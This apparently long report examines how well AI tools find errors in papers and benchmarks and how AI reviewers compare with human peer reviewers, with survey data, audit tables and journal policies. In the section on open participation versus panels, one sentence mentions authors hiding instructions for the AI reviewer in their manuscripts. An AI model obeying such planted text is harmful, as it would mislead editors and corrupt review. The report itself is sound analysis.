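Survey responses record general impressions, but a specialist can confirm or reject a claim that a particular equation is wrong. The Black Spatula Project asks volunteers to help check such claims. It is named after a study that warned of flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025) reports that an arithmetic error in the study made the level of one chemical appear to exceed the safe limit when it was ten times lower. Researchers then showed that an AI model could have found the error in seconds.

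Volunteers in The Black Spatula Project run papers through any language model they have and record the results in shared spreadsheets. Experts willing to verify the results add their names and fields to a list. The project had analysed about 500 papers by early 2025, according to Nature, but its page doesn't give the number of flags that experts have checked or confirmed, so the total can't show how often the models were right. It also can't be used to estimate how common errors are in science, because the project invites volunteers to try papers they like or to draw on a collection of withdrawn ones. In FQxI's *The AI Paper Proofers*, the founder, Steve Newman, said that the project became far more complicated than he had imagined and that some of its questions were "almost philosophical".

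Bianchi and colleagues used a GPT-5-based tool to examine 2,500 published AI papers for objective errors, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated table entries. From the papers with at least one potentially serious flag, they picked 60 at random and divided them among themselves. They checked all 316 flags in those papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. The tool had marked 76 of the confirmed errors as potentially serious, and they agreed with that rating for 62.

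This is the most useful figure available for such tools, but the people who judged the flags were evaluating their own tool, and no outside group repeated the check. They also checked fewer than 3% of the roughly 11,650 flags in the full collection, all from papers with a potentially serious flag, so the precision may be different for ordinary papers. The researchers who wrote the 60 papers would have been good second judges, though with the opposite bias.

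To measure recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that members of the team had helped write, and the tool found 60% of them. If this recall and the tool's precision hold for the whole collection, the average paper contains about 6.5 real errors, and the tool's 4.66 flags per paper include about 3.9 of them. This estimate is very rough, because people who plant errors may choose ones that are easier or harder to find than real mistakes.

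A precision of 83% is good for an author correcting a draft, but poor for a public list of other people's mistakes. If the tool's mistakes were independent, a paper with five flags would have a 60% chance of at least one false flag. Academica's *How AI tools are being used to identify errors in research papers* reports that some researchers worry about false accusations damaging reputations. It seems sensible to have a specialist confirm each flag and to give the paper's authors time to reply before anyone publishes the flag.

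### Correcting Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions for testing language models, with contributions from nearly 1,000 experts. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a $500,000 prize pool for the best 550 questions and an offer of co-authorship to anyone whose question was accepted. Several leading models had to fail a question before reviewers with graduate degrees assessed it.

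This filter also lets wrong answers through. If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong official answers, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. All 50 faulty questions pass, along with 190 good ones, and the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. The human reviewers were unlikely to catch every faulty question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full.

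The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that the organisers held a public review period after releasing the exam and invited corrections. Researchers at FutureHouse audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with some independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions.

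*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba later reviewed the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question and its official answer. Several language models also attempted each question repeatedly, which flagged cases where their answers differed from the official one. Alibaba's own experts then decided whether the question could stay unchanged. If it had a repairable fault, two outside teams independently proposed corrections, language models sometimes suggested others, and Alibaba's experts chose or combined them.

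They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The revisions corrected faults in notation as well as wrong answers, and "uncertain" often means that the team lacked the right specialist or that experts couldn't agree. More than 668 of the original questions may therefore have been sound.

The effect on scores better indicates how many questions had serious errors. Eight language models scored 7–10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam, and 30–40 points higher on questions where the wording or the official answer had been wrong. If their scores on the remaining questions barely changed, roughly a quarter of the questions had such an error. This is close to FutureHouse's figure, although FutureHouse looked only at chemistry and biology.

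The higher scores don't prove that the corrections are right, because language models helped to find the faults and suggest the repairs. If a new answer repeats a mistake that many models make, their scores rise too. Alibaba also develops language models. Its experts made the final decisions, which reduces the risk. A stronger test would have outside specialists solve a random sample of the revised questions without seeing the old or new answers.

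FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows that a human spot check can badly underestimate errors. Epoch AI had estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, so the earlier human reviewers may have followed the official solutions without solving the problems themselves.

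### Open participation or a recruited panel?

The AAAI survey covered far more papers than any panel could, but more than 90% of the AI reviews received no response, even assuming that every response about an AI review concerned a different paper. Each response also rated a review as a whole, whereas the scientists in the audit by Kim, Yoon and colleagues judged every criticism in the reviews of 82 papers. An editor can learn more from the audit about how often an AI reviewer is wrong, and more from the survey about whether authors will accept AI reviews, if enough people answer it.

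Open projects have an advantage over panels when a question needs rare expertise, because a panel has only the knowledge of the people its organisers found. Zhai and colleagues labelled each uncertain question with the kind of specialist who could resolve it, so that the one person who knows the subject can come forward. But an open project also needs to confirm that volunteers are specialists, since a name on a sign-up sheet isn't evidence of expertise.

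Open participation isn't always faster. AAAI collected its responses during a review process that ran from August to November 2025, whereas recruitment for the audit took about seven months. But people had been able to report errors in Humanity's Last Exam for about a year before a full revision appeared, and that revision came from Alibaba, which used paid experts. Volunteers tend to check what interests them, so somebody still has to organise the work if every item needs a verdict.

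Credit partly explains this, because the exam's organisers promised money and authorship to people who wrote questions the models got wrong, and a question whose official answer was wrong could earn both. Rewards for finding errors would balance that incentive, and Epoch AI has run an error-bounty programme for FrontierMath. Only confirmed errors should earn a reward, because a language model can produce a hundred plausible error reports for almost nothing and a specialist has to read them. A panel's organisers can pay 45 people or name them as co-authors, but neither is practical for thousands of survey respondents.

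Confidentiality restricts what a community can check. AAAI asked only people who already had access to the manuscripts, and its agreement with OpenAI prevented the company from logging the manuscripts. Volunteers like those in the Black Spatula Project have to wait until a paper is public, and by then an error may already have misled readers. A panel can work on unpublished manuscripts if its members agree to keep them private. The same trade-off applies to FrontierMath. Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems secret so that models can't train on the answers, but this also stops most mathematicians from finding the mistakes.

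A panel is harder to game than an open survey or an open search for errors, provided that its organisers choose the papers and keep the judges away from anyone with a stake in the result. Authors can use an open survey to reward a lenient system and punish a strict one, and volunteers in an open search can concentrate on a rival's papers. Authors may also start writing for the AI reviewer, as some AAAI respondents feared, or hide instructions to it in their manuscripts. Biswas and colleagues withheld their exact prompts to make this harder, which protects future conferences but also prevents outsiders from rerunning the system on papers they choose.

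## When could the human check be reduced?

Journals and conferences are running short of reviewers. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) reports that TMLR, a machine-learning journal, used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19. When reviewers can't keep up, their judgments get noisier, and authors have more reason to submit sloppy papers in the hope of getting lucky. Scalene (2025), a newsletter on peer review, expresses doubt that purely human reviewing can keep growing with demand.

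### Proposals for fewer human reviewers

King and Worthington, whose former editors usually preferred AI reviews to human ones, suggest that some journals could stop routinely commissioning human reviews. According to Times Higher Education, the author would submit the paper, an AI review made with the journal's official prompt, and a reply to that review. The editor would judge all three, perhaps with a second AI review from private prompts, and would call in a human reviewer only if necessary. King imagines the process taking a week and a half. He also thinks AI reviews are more accurate, less biased and not influenced by a wish to avoid offending.

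The author's reply is a good safeguard against false criticisms because the author can quote the passage that disproves them. But authors have no reason to point out flaws that the AI missed, and a second AI review may miss them too. Authors could also rerun the official prompt and revise until it produces no more criticisms. Some of those revisions would improve the paper, but others would only hide its weaknesses, so the private prompts are an important part of the plan.

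Kim, Yoon and colleagues want AI reviewers to complement human ones, mainly because AI reviewers tend to notice the same things as each other. A panel is valuable because its members notice different things.

### Reasons to keep a human reviewer even if AI is better

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue for keeping a human reviewer even if AI becomes more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. The reviewer, whom the editor knows by name, should understand and evaluate a paper's central argument and answer for the recommendation. AI could check statistics, code and references, as long as its use is disclosed.

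In their view, one aim of science is for people to understand the world and pass that understanding on. Peer review tests whether other people can understand a result and whether it matters to their field, and an accurate AI verdict does not establish either. Their example is the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026. A computer can check the proofs of many of these results, which can establish that a result is correct even if no mathematician knows why it holds.

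Scientists already depend on experts whose work they can't follow. Heidari and Mohseni argue that depending on AI is different, because colleagues can question a human expert and hold that person responsible. They also liken deciding which research is important to holding an election. A perfect prediction of the result wouldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from the citizens who deliberate and vote.

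This argument supports having one informed person per paper, but not necessarily three. King and Worthington's editor could be that person if the editor can explain the decision without relying on the AI review. Many editors would struggle with papers outside their specialty. The AI reviewers' most common weakness in the audit was ignorance of a field's norms, which is hard for an outsider to notice.

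In an essay for Times Higher Education, Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath describes review as a conversation among peers. He argues that a peer knows the field's disputes, cares whether a finding is true and can change their mind, whereas an author can't meaningfully persuade a bot and may put less effort into trying. He is only partly right about persuasion, because Kim, Yoon and colleagues have built a public reviewing tool in which authors can dispute a criticism and the AI is meant to concede if the argument is sound. But no colleague learns more about the paper when the AI concedes, and Bhardwaj is mostly concerned with that loss.

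Journals could also respond to the shortage by reviewing fewer papers. TMLR has announced a limit on submissions per author. Times Higher Education's *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research* argues that universities should reward quality over quantity, which would reduce submissions and give reviewers more time for each.

### Do AI and human reviewers find the same problems?

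To measure overlap, Kim, Yoon and colleagues split each review item into a target (the part of the paper it concerns), a criticism (what is wrong there) and the evidence. Two items overlap if they share both target and criticism, even when they cite different evidence. If one reviewer says Figure 2 lacks error bars and another dislikes its colours, their items share a target but don't overlap. A language model, GPT-5.4, compared the items in pairs, and the researchers corrected the totals for its known error rates.

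| Items written by | Different targets | Same target, different criticism | Same criticism | 95% confidence interval for same criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 88.3% | 8.4% | 3.4% | 0–7.7% |
| A human and an AI | 80.1% | 14.8% | 5.1% | 0.3–9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 58.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% | 16.2–25.4% |

Pairs of items from two AI reviews match about six times as often as pairs from two human reviews, but the difference in review length exaggerates the gap. Human reviews average 8.8 items. If each item matches at most one item in the other review, no more than about 11% of the pairs can match. AI reviews average 4.2 items, so their maximum is about 24%. AI reviewers reach almost 90% of their maximum and humans about 30% of theirs, a threefold difference.

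The human figure is also sensitive to a few matching errors. GPT-5.4 matched 6.0% of the human pairs before correction. It had wrongly matched 3 of the 94 pairs in its test set, so the correction treats about half of its human matches as false. With one wrong match, the corrected figure would have been 5.7%, and with six it would have been zero. The test set also contained no pairs of human items. AI reviewers clearly overlap more than humans do, but nobody knows the exact ratio.

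For an editor, it is more useful to know what share of one human reviewer's items somebody else would also have raised.

| Who else reviews the paper | Same target | Same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Another human | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

One AI reviewer replaces a human's criticisms about as well as another human does, while raising half as many. Three AI reviewers look at most of the same parts of a paper as human reviewers but raise less than half of the same criticisms. That share rises to 59.2% for the human criticisms that scientists rated fully positive. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* found a similar pattern, in which GPT-5 raised 46% of the human concerns classed as essential and only 12% of the minor ones.

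Three new human reviewers wouldn't repeat all the old criticisms either, so the heavy loss suggested by the 46.3% may not come entirely from using AI. If each new reviewer independently raised 25.8% of the old criticisms, the three together would raise 59%. The actual share would probably be lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious flaws. Kim, Yoon and colleagues don't report a comparison with new human reviewers, which would show how much of the loss comes from using AI and how much from changing reviewers.

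Of the items AI reviewers raised, 26% have no human counterpart. Scientists rated 48% of these fully positive, a slightly lower share than for items that humans also raised. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel would therefore give an author about one new criticism per paper, and about one fully positive new criticism every two papers.

### Replacing one, two or three reviewers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues also used the audit to simulate mixed panels. They took the 53 papers with three human and three AI reviews and averaged the results over every possible combination. An item counts as useful here if it is fully positive and no other reviewer on the panel raised it.

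| Panel | Items per paper | Not fully positive | Useful (95% confidence interval) | Not fully positive per useful item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | 25.8 | 14.6 | 3.9 (3.0–4.8) | 3.7 |
| 2 humans, 1 AI | 21.4 | 11.5 | 3.9 (3.2–4.6) | 3.0 |
| 1 human, 2 AI | 17.1 | 8.4 | 3.5 (2.9–4.1) | 2.4 |
| 3 AI | 12.7 | 5.2 | 1.8 (1.4–2.2) | 2.9 |

Replacing one of the three human reviewers with an AI doesn't reduce the number of useful items and gives the author a little less to read. Replacing two may reduce the number slightly. Replacing all three cuts it by more than half, mainly because the AI reviewers repeat each other.

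However, the measure penalizes repetition too heavily. If two reviewers raise the same valid point, it isn't counted at all, even though the author still learns about it and may take it more seriously. The all-AI panel produces 7.5 fully positive items per paper, of which 1.8 are unique. If two or three reviewers raised each of the remaining points, the panel made about four or five different fully positive points. The same rough calculation gives six to eight for three humans, so the all-AI panel makes about 60% as many useful points as the human panel, rather than 46%.

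A second problem puts the humans at a disadvantage. The simulation apparently uses GPT-5.4's individual matches, and correcting the totals can't fix errors in those matches. Longer reviews give GPT-5.4 more chances to find a false match, so it probably labels too many human items as repeats.

The AI reviewers could also write at most five items each. In a separate test on the benchmark built from the audit, raising the limit to 15 increased a GPT-5.4 reviewer's output from 3.6 to 7.4 items per paper. The reviewer found 42% of the benchmark's human criticisms, up from 27%, with no loss of precision. An all-AI panel without the tight limit would probably cover more.

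Editors could shorten the reviews further by having an AI meta-reviewer delete every item it doesn't rate as fully positive. With three human reviewers, this filter cuts the faulty items from 14.6 to 5.3 per paper, but also the useful ones from 3.9 to 1.9. Kim, Yoon and colleagues recommend two humans and one AI for journals that want to keep today's amount of useful feedback. If editors' time is the main constraint, they suggest one human and two AIs with the filter. They would use a filtered all-AI panel only for a shortlist, for example when an editor screens new submissions.

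The most serious risk in King and Worthington's plan is that a panel with fewer humans would let through a paper that three humans would have stopped. The simulation can't show whether this would happen, because all the papers in the audit were eventually published, mostly in *Nature Communications*.

### What better models could and couldn't settle

Better models could fix many plain mistakes. Kim, Yoon and colleagues blame limited memory when AI reviewers claim that a paper lacks something it contains. A model that has to read more files than it can hold in memory summarises them and loses details. Poor scoring also looks fixable. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, GPT-5 gave 50 ICLR submissions an average score of 6.8, while human reviewers gave 4.3. Its scores still correlated with the human ones at 0.62, so an editor could correct for much of the inflation. Llama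 4 and Qwen3 gave average scores of 7.9 and barely distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones.

A journal that relies on a model's accuracy has to keep measuring it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) warns that undocumented details of the setup can change how well an AI reviewer appears to perform. A result for one model and prompt may not hold after an update.

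An AI reviewer's accuracy doesn't determine how demanding its review should be. In the audit, an AI reviewer criticised an ecology paper because its models explained only 5–36% of the variation in biodiversity. A scientist commented, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!" and called 36% impressive. A better model could learn what ecologists normally accept, but that wouldn't show whether they should accept it, and a model trained to follow a field's norms might stop producing criticism of them. The same applies to particle physicists' practice of keeping details of their analyses internal.

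Reviewers' demands also take up authors' time. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* reports that when a criticism came with a proposed remedy, GPT-5 asked for a new experiment or analysis 61% of the time and human reviewers 36%. Somebody has to decide when another experiment is worth the work, and King himself asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should decide what good science is.

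Loss of variety could get worse as models improve, because accurate reviewers should agree more often about a paper's main flaw. This is mostly harmless for a single paper but matters more across a whole field. Inconsistent human reviewing is unfair, but it gives unusual work several chances. Suppose an unconventional paper has a 10% chance of acceptance at each of five journals. If their reviewers judge independently, at least one journal will accept it 41% of the time. If all five follow the same model, which gives the same verdict every time, the chance of any acceptance stays at 10%.

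Journals could use different models, or tell each AI reviewer to examine a different part of the paper. Heidari and Mohseni accept that more capable systems might vary their own assumptions and methods. But the three models in the audit came from three companies and still overlapped heavily, so using models from several companies may not be enough.

Responsibility doesn't depend on accuracy either. Bhardwaj asks who is answerable if a bot's output in effect decides a paper's fate. A journal can name an editor as responsible, but this does little if the editor can only repeat what the AI wrote. Heidari and Mohseni's requirement is easier to enforce than a rule about when reviewers may consult AI, because an editor can ask a reviewer to explain a recommendation but can't see when the reviewer consulted AI.

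### What journals and conferences allow

In May 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* collected the rules for reviewers at 63 conferences on AI and related fields and 48 leading medical journals.

| Policy on AI use in reviewing | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Partly allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |
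| Run by the conference or journal itself | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

AAAI and the journal *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging* are the two venues that run AI-assisted reviewing themselves. Conferences that partly allow AI mostly let reviewers use it to polish their language. The 28 bans at medical journals reflect fewer than 28 separate decisions, because seven are at *Lancet* titles and five at *JAMA* titles.

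Other fields are just as divided. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) lists journal policies as of 30 September. One accounting journal forbids reviewers to use AI even to improve the language of a finished report, while an economics journal permits AI if reviewers disclose it and the tool is guaranteed not to train on the manuscript.

These rules change quickly. ICML banned language models for reviewers in 2025 and offered its two policies a year later. Elsevier, which publishes the *Lancet* journals, updated its policy in June 2026, after the survey. Careful readers can also classify the same conference differently. Kim, Deng and colleagues list the computer-vision conference ECCV 2026 among those that prohibit AI, while the May survey lists it as allowing AI for polishing.

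Many restrictions don't depend on how good AI reviews are. Of the 18 medical journals that partly allow AI, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript, in order to protect confidentiality. A journal could address that concern by running a model on its own computers or signing a contract like AAAI's with OpenAI, without changing its position on whether AI should review papers.
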